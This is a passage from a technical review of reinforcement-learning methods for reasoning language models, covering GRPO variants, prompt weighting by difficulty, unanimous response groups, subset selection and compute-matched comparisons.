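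The hardest quarter of the simulated prompts reached an average success rate of 0.99 with GRPO and 0.88 with Dr. GRPO. Part of that difference may be unrelated to difficulty. Since σ is never above 0.5, Dr. GRPO's updates are at most half as large as GRPO's, so it trains more slowly on every prompt unless a higher learning rate compensates.

### More weight on hard prompts

Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, argue that GRPO gives hard prompts too little weight. Models trained directly on right answers, as in image classification, usually maximize the logarithm of the right answer's probability. Tajwar and colleagues propose the same objective for reinforcement learning, log p, where p is the probability that the model answers the prompt correctly. The gradient of log p is ∇p/p, so the same small increase in p counts 50 times as much at p = 0.01 as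 at p = 0.5.

The logarithm can be written as a series:

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

Here (1 − p)^k is the chance that k responses are all wrong. Maximising p is the same as keeping only the first term. The later terms reward the model for solving a problem at least once in many attempts, which matters most when p is small.

A group of limited size can't estimate the whole series, but a one-line change to GRPO estimates as much of it as the group allows. The trainer divides by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation:

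A = (r − mean) / mean

With two correct answers out of eight, the advantages are +3 and −1 instead of +1.73 and −0.58. The ratio between them is the same, so the method, MaxRL, changes how much the prompt counts but not the balance between its right and wrong answers. If f is the fraction of correct responses, the update is (1 − f)(s̄₊ − s̄₋). Averaged over many groups, the weight on ∇p is

(1 − (1 − p)^(G−1)) / p

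which approaches 1/p as G grows. In most methods, a larger group only reduces noise, but in MaxRL it also moves the objective closer to log p.

Tajwar and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters for 1,000 steps, with 256 prompts per step and 16 responses per prompt. On four mathematics benchmarks, MaxRL matched or exceeded GRPO's accuracy. It had a clearer advantage in pass@k, the chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts, where it scored higher than both GRPO and the untrained model in seven of eight comparisons. In a maze task with a very small model and a million different mazes, GRPO with 128 responses per prompt did worse than MaxRL with 16.

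MaxRL's updates are noisier than GRPO's. If the score vectors of right and wrong answers differ only by random scatter, GRPO moves the weights equally far for every mixed group, while MaxRL with groups of 16 moves them almost four times as far for a group with one correct answer as for an evenly split one. A lucky guess on a hard problem therefore has a large effect. MaxRL also started more slowly when Tajwar and colleagues trained a 360-million-parameter model on GSM8K for 50 epochs. GRPO peaked at around epoch 10, and MaxRL overtook it only at around epoch 30.

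To give hard prompts more weight, Gan and colleagues instead double the advantages of correct responses in any group that is less than half correct. They added this change to *DAPO* and trained two Qwen3 base models for 200 steps, trying several multipliers. The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Multiplier | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (*DAPO*) | 34.6% | 41.5% |
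| 1.5 | 39.0% | 44.9% |
| 2 | 39.6% | 46.9% |
| 2.5 | 36.3% | 44.5% |

Every multiplier above 1 helped, so the gain doesn't depend on using test scores to pick the best one. It's less clear why they helped. Doubling the correct responses' advantages multiplies the group's average update by 2 − p, which is 1.9 at p = 0.1, so the method roughly doubles the weight of hard prompts. It also makes the advantages in those groups sum to more than zero, which raises the probability of whichever responses the model sampled. Doubling all the advantages in the same groups would show which change matters.

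### More weight on medium difficulty

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable*, argue that extra weight on the hardest prompts is mostly wasted, because the model so rarely finds a correct answer to learn from. Their method, CoDaPO, multiplies GRPO's update by

c × (1 − 4(d − ½)²)

where d is the fraction of wrong responses and c is the model's confidence, the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The difficulty factor equals 4f(1 − f), which is 1 for an evenly split group and 0.23 for one with a single correct answer out of 16.

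The next table compares how much weight each method puts on a small gain in success rate, relative to the weight it puts on the same gain at p = 0.5. The figures follow from the update formulas for groups of 16 and leave out CoDaPO's confidence factor.

| Success rate p | Dr. GRPO | GRPO | MaxRL | CoDaPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 1.9 | 7.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
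| 0.9 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Zhou and colleagues tested four difficulty factors on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, combining each with four ways of using confidence. Averaging their results over the confidence settings gives these accuracies on MATH-500 and two years of AIME.

| Prompts favored | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 30.4% |
| Hard | 30.3% |
| Easy | 31.3% |
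| Very hard and very easy | 29.9% |
| Medium | 31.5% |

Favoring easy prompts beat favoring hard ones under all four confidence settings, the opposite of what we would expect from MaxRL. The differences are small, though, and the combination that Zhou and colleagues adopted scored 32.0% in this comparison and 31.5% in another, so a half-point difference means little. Their full method gained more, scoring 41.3% on seven benchmarks against GRPO's 39.1%, but it also uses half its budget to generate new responses to the four highest-valued prompts in each batch. In their ablation, this resampling improved the score slightly more than the weighting did.

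The two sets of results may be compatible. Zhou and colleagues used 128 responses per step (eight for each of 16 prompts), while Tajwar and colleagues used 4,096. One lucky answer to a hard prompt can dominate the smaller batch, but many such answers average out in the larger one. MaxRL started slowly on GSM8K, which suggests that the length of training matters too. CoDaPO also improved pass@k, so that metric doesn't distinguish the two sides. On AIME 2025, the model trained with CoDaPO solved 16 of 30 problems at least once in 128 attempts, compared with 14 for GRPO.

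### All-wrong or all-correct groups

A related dispute is whether GRPO's strength lies in how it treats mixed groups at all. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, credit most of its advantage over a simpler algorithm to the fact that it ignores all-wrong groups. They compared these methods:

- Reinforce uses the raw reward as the advantage, +1 for a correct response and −1 for a wrong one.
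- RAFT discards the wrong responses and trains on the correct ones as if they were ordinary training text.
- RAFT++ adds GRPO's probability ratio and clipping to RAFT.
- Reinforce-Rej is Reinforce without the unanimous groups.

They trained on a collection of about 860,000 mathematics problems, with four responses to each prompt, and averaged accuracy over three benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
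|---|---|---|
| Reinforce | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| Reinforce-Rej | 56.4% | 28.5% |

They then changed Reinforce one step at a time on the Llama model and tracked the training reward. Removing all-wrong groups improved it most, while removing only all-correct groups helped little. Removing both gave a slightly higher reward and steadier entropy, and also dividing by the standard deviation added almost nothing.

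This shows that giving all-wrong groups an advantage of −1 can do harm. It doesn't show that removing them helps GRPO, which already gives them an advantage of zero. Nie and colleagues' Sign advantage is identical to Reinforce's, but much of its large gain on GSM8K probably came from correcting length and format.

One result doesn't fit Xiong and colleagues' explanation. In another version of Reinforce, they subtracted the group's mean reward. This gives every unanimous group an advantage of zero, so it should have helped about as much as removing those groups. But the training reward didn't improve, and the model drifted further from its starting point. This version differs from the filtered one in the loss normaliser and in how it treats mixed groups. In a group with one correct answer out of four, the filtered version uses advantages of +1 and −1, while subtracting the mean gives +1.5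 and −0.5. Either one of these differences matters more than the paper suggests, or chance variation between runs accounts for the gap.

Removing all-correct groups may have had a weak effect only because there were few of them. The Llama model averaged 13% on the benchmarks before training. At a success rate of 0.25, 32% of groups of four responses are all wrong and 0.4% are all correct.

Reinforce and RAFT keep reinforcing all-correct groups, which can reduce diversity. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but its entropy fell quickly, its progress slowed at around iteration 100, and GRPO overtook it. GRPO avoids this problem on all-correct groups but not on nearly correct ones, because its weight on a gain in the success rate p rises again as p approaches 1. Tajwar and colleagues suspect that this contributes to the loss of pass@k often seen after GRPO training on easy data, but they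 leave testing this explanation to future work. MaxRL scales a group with seven correct answers out of eight by 0.125, compared with 0.33 for GRPO.

### Training on part of a group

Computing gradients takes far more memory than generating responses, so a trainer may be able to generate more responses than it can train on. In *Not All Rollouts are Useful*, Xu, Savani and colleagues (2025) generate n responses to each prompt and train on only m of them. Their method, PODS, picks the subset of m responses whose rewards have the highest variance, then recomputes the advantages within that subset.

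The best subset consists of some number of the highest-reward responses and the rest from the lowest, so the trainer finds it by sorting the rewards and trying each split. This works because replacing a response whose reward is below the subset's mean with an unused one whose reward is even lower can't reduce the variance, and neither can replacing one above the mean with an unused one that is even higher. With right-or-wrong rewards, the trainer takes m/2 correct and m/2 wrong responses, or as close to that as the group allows.

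Xu and colleagues tested PODS on models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, usually keeping a quarter of the responses. In six setups covering mathematics and chemistry, it reached GRPO's best accuracy at least 1.7 times as fast. In four of these, however, PODS usually generated several times as many responses per prompt as GRPO did, which by itself makes unanimous groups rarer. A comparison of selection rules on GSM8K avoids this problem because each rule generated and kept the same number of responses. In that comparison, choosing responses for variance in reward beat choosing at random.

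Selecting for variance also changes the weight of each prompt. If a group has at least m/2 responses of each kind, the subset is always evenly split and σ is 0.5. The average update is then

0.5 × ∇p / (p(1 − p)) = 0.5 × ∇ log(p/(1 − p))

so the method maximises the log-odds of success. A gain at p = 0.2 counts 1.6 times as much as one at p = 0.5, compared with 1.25 times under GRPO. Some of the benefit of PODS may therefore come from giving harder and easier prompts more weight. The formula is only approximate for these experiments, in which the reward also included points for format.

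Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learn from the Gap*, remove responses that resemble each other. Their method, FastRL, works as follows:

1. The trainer computes advantages from the full group and sorts the responses into classes with equal advantages.
2. It goes through each class and compares each response with those it has already kept. The distance between two responses is 1 minus the share of their short word sequences that they have in common.
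3. It drops a response whose distance from any kept response is below 0.8.
4. If it has been dropping many responses, it generates fewer in the next epoch.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images and text, was trained on geometry problems with eight responses per prompt. The table gives average accuracy on four other benchmarks.

| Responses kept | Accuracy | Speed relative to GRPO |
|---|---|---|
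| All (GRPO) | 51.3% | 1.0 |
| 75%, at random | 51.8% | 1.3 |
| 50%, at random | 51.6% | 1.6 |
| 25%, at random | 50.1% | 2.1 |
| One per advantage value | 52.1% | 2.35 |
| FastRL | 52.6% | 2.1 |

Yang and colleagues keep one response per advantage value, which often leaves just one right and one wrong answer, yet accuracy didn't fall. Differences of half a point are again uncertain, since dropping a random quarter of the responses also appeared to help. The two-point gap between their rule and keeping only a random quarter of the group is stronger evidence. A random quarter can leave out the only correct response, while their rule always keeps at least one correct and one incorrect response.

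Their rule also changes the relative weight of correct and wrong responses. In the full group, the advantages of correct and wrong responses sum to zero. If two of eight answers are correct, keeping one of each makes the correct answer count three times as much as the wrong one. On hard prompts, this resembles the extra weight that Gan and colleagues give to correct responses. On easy prompts, it gives more weight to the rare mistake instead. The gain may therefore come from this change in weighting as well as from removing duplicates.

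### Training on winners only

How much a model loses by ignoring its wrong responses depends on the success rate p. In a large group, correct responses contribute σ∇p/p to the average update and wrong ones contribute σ∇p/(1 − p), so the wrong responses' share of the update is p. At a success rate of 0.1, wrong responses make up 90% of the group but supply only 10% of the average update, while at 0.9 they are 10% of the group and supply 90%.

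YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026) train only on responses with positive advantages in *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization*. They compute advantages from the whole group and set the negative ones to zero. With right-or-wrong rewards and no division by the standard deviation, the average update is (1 − p)∇p, where p is the model's success rate on the prompt, so prompts it already solves reliably contribute little. Dividing by the number of correct responses instead of the group size would give ((1 − p)/p)∇p, which is close to MaxRL's weighting on hard prompts. They chose to divide by the group size because the alternative could overweight rare or accidental successes.

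Their case against negative updates starts from a single token. Let C be the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible next tokens. If the sampled token has probability p_s, a small step of size η with advantage A changes the probability of any other token i by about

η A p_i (C − p_s − p_i)

They call a sampled token a peak if its probability is at least C and a valley otherwise. With three tokens at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, C is 0.54, so only the most likely token is a peak. Penalising a peak spreads probability over the alternatives and tends to raise entropy, while penalising a valley concentrates probability and lowers entropy. Rewarding a token has the opposite effects.

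They tested this by training SmolLM3-3B on mathematics problems with only one kind of update at a time.

| Updates used | Result |
|---|---|
| Rewarded peaks | Stable, but progress soon stopped |
| Rewarded valleys | Entropy rose and training collapsed |
| Penalised peaks | Entropy rose and training collapsed |
| Penalised valleys | Early gains, then repetitive text |
| All rewarded tokens | About as good as *DAPO* |
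| All penalised tokens | Fast early gains, then collapse |

Rewarding only valley tokens is as destructive as penalising peak tokens, so negative updates are not the only dangerous kind. Positive updates worked when they included both peak and valley tokens, whose effects on entropy offset each other. The experiment also doesn't show that negative updates cause harm when combined with positive ones, as in GRPO.

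In full training runs, the winners-only method, WAPO, did best on questions that require combining several documents. It beat the next best stable method by 3.2% to 10.6% with Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, partly because some of the other methods collapsed or stopped improving early. On mathematics, it roughly matched the other methods. The Qwen model trained on mathematics scored 38.4% on AIME 2025 with WAPO and 45.1% with GRPO.

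Other evidence on winners-only training is mixed, but the methods differ in more than their use of wrong answers. RAFT++ lost entropy quickly, which Xiong and colleagues attribute to the lack of negative examples. But it also trains at full strength on all-correct groups, which WAPO ignores, so those groups could be the cause. Xu and colleagues found that keeping only the highest-reward responses worked worse than choosing for variance, and they attribute this to the missing negative feedback. But their method recomputes advantages within the subset. If 20 of 64 responses are correct and the trainer keeps the best 16, all 16 have the same reward and the reward gradient is zero, as in a unanimous group. The 
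poor result is therefore weak evidence about learning from winners.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

Nearly every method here changes the weight of each prompt along with something else, so a decisive experiment would vary prompt weight, the use of wrong responses and the choice of subset separately. It would mask unanimous groups in every run, leave out the KL penalty, generate the same number of responses per update and tune the learning rate for each version.

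One set of runs would multiply the same difference, s̄₊ − s̄₋, by each of four prompt weights: f(1 − f) for Dr. GRPO, √(f(1 − f)) for GRPO, 1 − f for MaxRL, and (f(1 − f))^1.5 for CoDaPO's difficulty factor. Repeating the runs with small and large batches would test whether noise explains why Zhou and colleagues found no benefit from favoring hard prompts. If MaxRL's weight performs best only with large batches or late in training, the best weighting depends on the training budget.

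Another set of runs would repeat each one but leave the wrong responses out of the update. Using s̄₊/(1 − f) in place of s̄₊ − s̄₋ keeps the average update nearly the same, so any difference in results would come from noise or from the effect on entropy. If training on only the correct responses matches training on the full group in accuracy and pass@k, the wrong responses matter mainly because their number sets the prompt's weight. If entropy falls faster and pass@k drops, the negative updates are needed to keep the model's answers diverse.

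A test of selection would compare training on all 64 generated responses, on 16 chosen at random, and on 16 chosen for variance. Rescaling the updates so that each prompt has the same average weight in all three versions would show whether the choice of responses matters apart from prompt difficulty. Each comparison needs several random seeds and separate results for prompts that started out easy, medium and hard, because a loss on easy prompts could cancel out a gain on hard ones in the overall average.

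## Whether the gains hold at equal compute and larger scale

Refilling the batch, skipping prompts and retiring easy ones all change how much compute an update takes as well as how much it improves the model. Whether such a method beats plain GRPO therefore depends on what the comparison holds equal. It also depends on how long the runs last, since a method that learns faster can still end at the same or lower accuracy.

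### Updates, responses and hours

A learning curve plots accuracy against the amount of training, which researchers measure in updates, responses generated or time. Dynamic sampling looks best when they count updates, because that count leaves out the extra responses generated to replace unanimous groups. If a share s of the sampled groups is unanimous, each update with dynamic sampling needs 1/(1 − s) times as many responses as a GRPO update. Dynamic sampling therefore has to reach the same accuracy in a fraction 1 − s of GRPO's updates just to match it on responses generated.

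The cost in time falls between the two. Let g be the fraction of a GRPO step that goes into generating and scoring responses. If that part grows in proportion to the number of responses and the rest of the step stays the same, a refilled step takes

1 + g × s/(1 − s)

times as long. The table uses s = 44%, the figure for Big-Math with groups of eight.

| Horizontal axis | Cost of a refilled update, relative to GRPO | Reduction in updates needed to break even |
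|---|---|---|
| Updates | 1 | 0% |
| Time, if generation takes 50% of a step | 1.4 | 28% |
| Time, if generation takes 90% of a step | 1.7 | 41% |
| Responses | 1.8 | 44% |

Idle hardware can absorb some of the extra groups, as *DAPO* argues, and the cost in time is then lower.

The ranking of two methods can reverse depending on what is held equal. With the smaller model that Le and colleagues trained, dynamic sampling beat GRPO after the same number of updates, but not after the same number of responses.

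### Learning speed and final accuracy

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) on comparing training recipes. They fitted a curve to each run that separates how fast the model learns from where it ends up:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems after C GPU-hours, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

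Khatri and colleagues' final recipe, ScaleRL, has A = 0.610, B = 1.92 and C_mid = 2,542. The model makes half of its gain in the first 2,542 GPU-hours and 90% in about 8,000 (2,542 × 9^(1/1.92)). Across three repeats, A varied by at most 0.015, so they treat differences below 0.02 as noise. In their longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted performance over the next 50,000.

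Short runs can't separate the ceiling from the speed. Around C_mid, the pass rate is close to a straight line in log C, with slope

(A − R₀) × B/4

so a 10% larger total gain and a 10% higher B produce the same slope. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the plateau usually appears only late in training, beyond the reach of most budgets. It compares the sigmoid with a straight line in log C. Both fit the data well (R² above 0.99 on average), and their forecasts were reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics but less so in coding and planning. Many studies of unanimous groups stop after a few hundred updates, so a higher score in them could reflect faster learning, a higher ceiling or both.

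### What filtering did in ScaleRL

Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with 48 prompts per update, 16 responses per prompt and no KL penalty. They tested each design choice alone in runs of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. They then combined the best choices and reverted them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, fitting a curve to the first half of each run and checking it against the second half.

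Two of the choices concern unanimous groups. Zero-variance filtering is the paper's term for masking, and No-Positive-Resampling permanently drops any prompt the model has solved at least 90% of the time. The table shows which parameter these and other choices changed.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Masking unanimous groups, tested alone | Higher A |
| Masking, within the full recipe | A the same to within 0.02 |
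| Retiring prompts solved at least 90% of the time, tested alone | Higher A |
| 32-bit precision in the output layer, tested alone | A from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| CISPO loss instead of *DAPO*'s, within the full recipe | B from 1.77 to 2.01, similar A |
| Batch of 2,048 responses instead of 768 | A from 0.610 to 0.645, C_mid from 2,542 to 10,909 |
| Responses of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | A from 0.610 to 0.645, C_mid from 2,542 to 11,272 |
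| Larger mixture-of-experts model | A from 0.610 to 0.710, C_mid from 2,542 to 4,242 |

The 16,000 GPU-hour runs are better evidence on masking than the short runs. The baseline in the short runs became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and the fits leave out the first 1,500, so each ceiling is extrapolated from little more than 2,000 GPU-hours of data. The precision fix shows how unreliable these early estimates can be. Added alone, it appeared to raise A by 0.09, but removing it from the full recipe made little difference to the same 8-billion-parameter model. Khatri and colleagues still keep such choices because they may add stability in other settings, and because the full recipe was slightly better overall than any version with one choice undone.

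The algebra of masking also predicts a small effect for a loss without auxiliary terms, because Adam cancels most of the change in scale. The cancellation is nearly exact here because Khatri and colleagues set the small constant in Adam's denominator to 10⁻¹⁵, far below the common 10⁻⁸.

Masking also saves less time in their system than it would elsewhere. Of the 80 GPUs in a run, 64 generate responses and 16 update the model. Removing unanimous groups from the loss reduces the work of only those 16, so it speeds up the run only if the other 64 would otherwise wait for them.

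The evidence on retiring prompts is less settled. Retirement raised the ceiling in the short runs, but the paper's introduction and the slides that Khatri and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026 both list data curricula among the choices that mainly affect efficiency. The paper's appendix lists seven choices that they undid in the long runs, and retirement isn't one of them. One pass through the data takes about 1,500 GPU-hours, so the rule could affect at most two further passes in the short runs.

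The 90% threshold also removes prompts that could still produce mixed groups. With 16 responses, a prompt reaches the threshold on a single visit if at least 15 are correct, which happens 14% of the time when the true success rate is 0.8. If the rule relied on one visit, it would sometimes permanently remove a problem that the model still gets wrong one time in five.

### Refilling as a larger batch

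Khatri and colleagues didn't test *DAPO*'s refilling, because they considered its effect similar to that of a larger batch. Refilling would also have been inefficient in their software, which assigns each generator a fixed share of the prompts in advance. A generator that drew many unanimous groups would have to keep sampling while the others waited.

When they compared ScaleRL with the *DAPO* recipe, they instead sampled 80 prompts per update and dropped the unanimous groups. More than 768 of the 1,280 responses remained, so fewer than 40% of the groups were unanimous. ScaleRL did better, but the two recipes also differ in their loss function, numerical precision and scheduling, so the result provides little evidence about the effect of refilling.

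Their batch-size runs are more informative, because a refilled batch moves the model in the same direction as a larger batch of ordinary GRPO. Going from 768 to 2,048 responses raised the ceiling by 0.035, more than the margin of error, but the model needed 4.3 times as much compute to make half its gain. On outside benchmarks, the runs with small batches stagnated early while the pass rate on held-out problems kept rising. If refilling works the same way, then at equal compute it should do worse than masking in short runs and better in long ones.

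Two things limit this inference. First, refilling would have enlarged the batch less than these runs did. At a unanimous share of 40%, it multiplies the number of sampled prompts by 1.67, compared with 2.67 in the experiment. A smaller increase, from 512 to 768 responses, raised the ceiling only from 0.605 to 0.610. Second, the slow start may come partly from the learning rate. Khatri and colleagues report a single learning rate for their reinforcement learning runs, and a larger batch usually works best with a higher one.

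### Keeping the batch full without waiting

Asynchronous systems remove the obstacle that Khatri and colleagues faced. *Grouped Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) guide to its open training code, first describes the simpler practice of skipping unanimous groups before packing responses together for training. The code also logs the share of responses that still have a gradient.

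For its Olmo 3 models, Ai2 added active sampling, which keeps the batch full. The generators continually take new prompts, and the trainer discards unanimous groups as they arrive and starts the update once it has enough mixed ones. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* (2025) explains the two techniques that make such a system fast. Continuous batching starts a new prompt as soon as a GPU has room, instead of waiting for the slowest response in a round. In-flight updates load new weights into the generators while responses are still in progress, so one long response can come from several versions of the model.

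With continuous batching, the trainer no longer has to run a whole extra round when it is a few groups short, but it still uses compute on every unanimous group it discards. Interconnects reports that the two techniques together give more than four times the throughput of standard implementations. That gain comes from keeping the hardware busy, so a system that masks unanimous groups without replacing them can get it too. The figure doesn't measure how much active sampling improves accuracy.

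Developers also adopt refilling without publishing a comparison. *ZGCM-1* (2026), the report on a fully open 7-billion-parameter model, describes a reinforcement learning stage that uses dynamic sampling to replace unanimous groups. The developers first removed problems that the initial model already solved often. They tried 24 problems per step with 16 responses each, and 384 problems with eight responses each, allowing up to 65,536 tokens per response. The report's benchmark scores come from the released checkpoint, which precedes the reinforcement learning, so they don't show whether refilling helped.

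### An image-quality model that went back to GRPO

*MR-IQA-2* did make a comparison and, as a result, dropped the refilling used in most of its early experiments. Replacing the 15.75% of groups that were unanimous took 1.866 times as many responses and raised the time per epoch from 0.81 to 1.13 hours (39.5%).

These two ratios and the formula for time imply that generation and scoring took about 46% of a GRPO epoch. To match GRPO's total time, the refilled run would have had to reach the same quality in 28% fewer epochs.

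The comparison gave both methods three epochs rather than equal time. Dynamic sampling slightly improved correlation with human ratings and lowered the mean absolute error by 0.138. The error measure is unstable, having gone from 0.566 to 0.228 between the second and third epochs of another run, so this apparently larger gain is less reliable. Three epochs of dynamic sampling took 3.4 hours, enough time for GRPO to complete more than four. The comparison therefore favors dynamic sampling, and its advantage is still small.

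The extra time was a particular obstacle because the developers wanted to train a larger model, with 4 billion parameters. Their final system takes even longer per response because a second model edits the image according to the response and a third rates the result. This raises the time per epoch from about 2 hours to about 12. When scoring takes this long, refilling time grows almost in proportion to the number of responses.

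### Leaving unanimous groups in

Leaving unanimous groups in the loss does little harm when they make up 15.75% of the total, because any auxiliary terms then weigh only 1.19 times as much relative to reward as they would after masking. The trainer spends some computation on gradients that contain no reward signal, but it doesn't have to generate extra responses or filter out groups.

In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) kept unanimous groups in the loss throughout their main experiments, which used about 120,000 GPU-hours on three models. They chose this recipe by testing the KL penalty and entropy bonus on two sets of mathematics problems, one easy and one hard. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved the easy problems in 30% to 60% of 16 attempts and the hard ones at most once in 16.

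Using both auxiliary terms on every group gave the highest reward on the easy problems, because they kept the model's entropy from collapsing, but it made training unstable on the hard problems. Removing the terms from unanimous groups reduced the instability, which supports the argument that auxiliary terms can dominate when most groups have no reward gradient. Removing them from every group worked better, and Cheng and colleagues then no longer used a filter.

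The long runs by Khatri and colleagues support the same conclusion, since the version that kept unanimous groups in the loss reached about the same ceiling as the full recipe. Keeping these groups is therefore reasonable when the loss has no auxiliary terms, or when those terms are useful for every group. It's harder to justify when nearly all groups are unanimous and an entropy bonus or KL penalty is active, or when the share of unanimous groups varies widely from one update to the next.

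### More responses or more prompts

A trainer with compute to spare could also use it to enlarge the groups, which makes unanimous ones rarer. Cheng and colleagues studied this choice by writing the total number of responses as

C = B_p × n × M

where B_p is the number of prompts per update, n the group size and M the number of updates. They count responses because nobody can predict before a run how many tokens it will generate, and they reached similar conclusions when they converted the results to tokens. They varied B_p from 32 to 1,024 and n from 8 to 2,048, and for each budget they looked for the combination with the highest reward on held-out problems.

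The best group size rises with the compute budget and then levels off. Small groups improve the model quickly at first but stop helping sooner. On the easy problems, the best size reached 512, and groups of 2,048 did no better. With 500 training problems instead of 6,000, the best size levelled off at 256 because the model began to overfit.

Avoiding unanimous groups can't explain this result at the start of training, because at most 5.8% of groups of eight are unanimous at success rates between 0.3 and 0.6. Avoiding them may matter later, when the model has nearly mastered the problems. At a success rate of 0.99, 92% of groups of eight are unanimous, compared with fewer than 1% of groups of 512.

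Larger groups also change how GRPO weights prompts. Averaged over many groups of size n, its update for one prompt is

(average σ) × ∇p / (p(1 − p))

and the average σ depends on n. With groups of eight, a small gain in success rate at p = 0.99 counts 1.4 times as much as the same gain at p = 0.5. With groups of 512, it counts 4.9 times as much. This would fit another of their findings on the easy problems, where larger groups mainly increased the share of problems that the model solved in all of four attempts. It can't be the whole explanation, because they saw the same trend with PPO.

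Cheng and colleagues explain the benefit of large groups in terms of interference, in which an update that helps on one problem hurts on another. At the same total number of responses, groups of 128 led to more even progress than groups of eight and left fewer problems unsolved.

On the hard problems, the best group size levelled off earlier, and groups of 512 lowered the final reward. This may be because larger groups are no more efficient at finding rare successes, and the model gets fewer updates. If each response has a 0.1% chance of being correct, a group of eight contains a correct answer 0.8% of the time and a group of 128 does so 12% of the time. The larger group uses 16 times as many responses to find a success 15 times as often. The best size also depends on the goal, because larger groups did more to raise the share of hard problems solved at least once in four attempts, while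 smaller ones made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

Varying the number of prompts per update changed the reward by 1.9% on the easy problems, compared with 9.2% for the group size. On the hard problems, the figures were 2.2% and 3.1%. Cheng and colleagues therefore recommend setting the group size according to the budget, using the fewest prompts per update that keep training stable, and using the rest of the budget for more updates.

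This seems to conflict with the results of Khatri and colleagues, who fixed the number of responses per batch and found that group size hardly mattered. Their ceilings were 0.585, 0.610, 0.590 and 0.595 for groups of 8, 16, 24 and 32. But those group sizes span a narrow range compared with one that goes up to 2,048, and the curves in *IsoCompute Playbook* separate mainly at high budgets. Khatri and colleagues expect that clearer differences may appear with much larger batches.

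The mix of problem difficulties also matters. When Cheng and colleagues trained only on problems that the model had failed in all of 128 attempts, it lost its ability to solve easier ones. Making half of the training problems easy largely prevented this, though the model did slightly worse on the hard ones. Adding very easy problems, with success rates of 0.6 to 0.9, didn't help and sometimes hurt. This gives some support for removing problems the model has nearly mastered, provided that enough moderately difficult ones remain.

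### The comparison still missing

None of these studies compares refilling with masking at equal compute in runs long enough to measure a ceiling. Khatri and colleagues masked without refilling, Cheng and colleagues used no filter in their main runs, and *MR-IQA-2* compared equal numbers of epochs. Khatri and colleagues' setup would suit such a test, starting with 48 prompts per update.

| Run | Prompts sampled per update | Groups in the loss |
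|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 48 | All 48 |
| Masked | 48 | Mixed groups only |
| Refilled | As many as it takes | 48 mixed groups |
| Larger masked batch | 48/(1 − s) | Mixed groups only, about 48 |

Comparing the refilled run with the masked one at equal GPU-hours would show whether a full batch is worth the compute needed to fill it. The masked run with a larger batch is a control. If refilling only enlarges the batch, this run's curve should nearly match the refilled run's.

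Each run needs its own learning rate. Cheng and colleagues got the best results by raising the rate with the square root of the batch size. If this rule applies to the number of mixed groups, the refilled run should use a rate 1/√(1 − s) times that of the masked run, or 1.3 times at s = 44%. In *Active RLOO*, a small student project, Liu tested whether learning-rate changes could explain the gains from filtering. The share of unanimous groups rose from about 22% to 60% over 100 steps, and hand-tuned learning-rate schedules didn't reproduce the gains. The experiment used one random seed, so the result is preliminary.

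The test would also need a second dataset. Interconnects points out that Khatri and colleagues used a single set of mathematics problems, which may be too easy for stronger models. Both the compute that refilling takes and its benefit depend on how many groups are unanimous. Running four versions with three seeds each on just one dataset would take 192,000 GPU-hours, at 16,000 per run, which is nearly half of what Khatri and colleagues used for their entire study.
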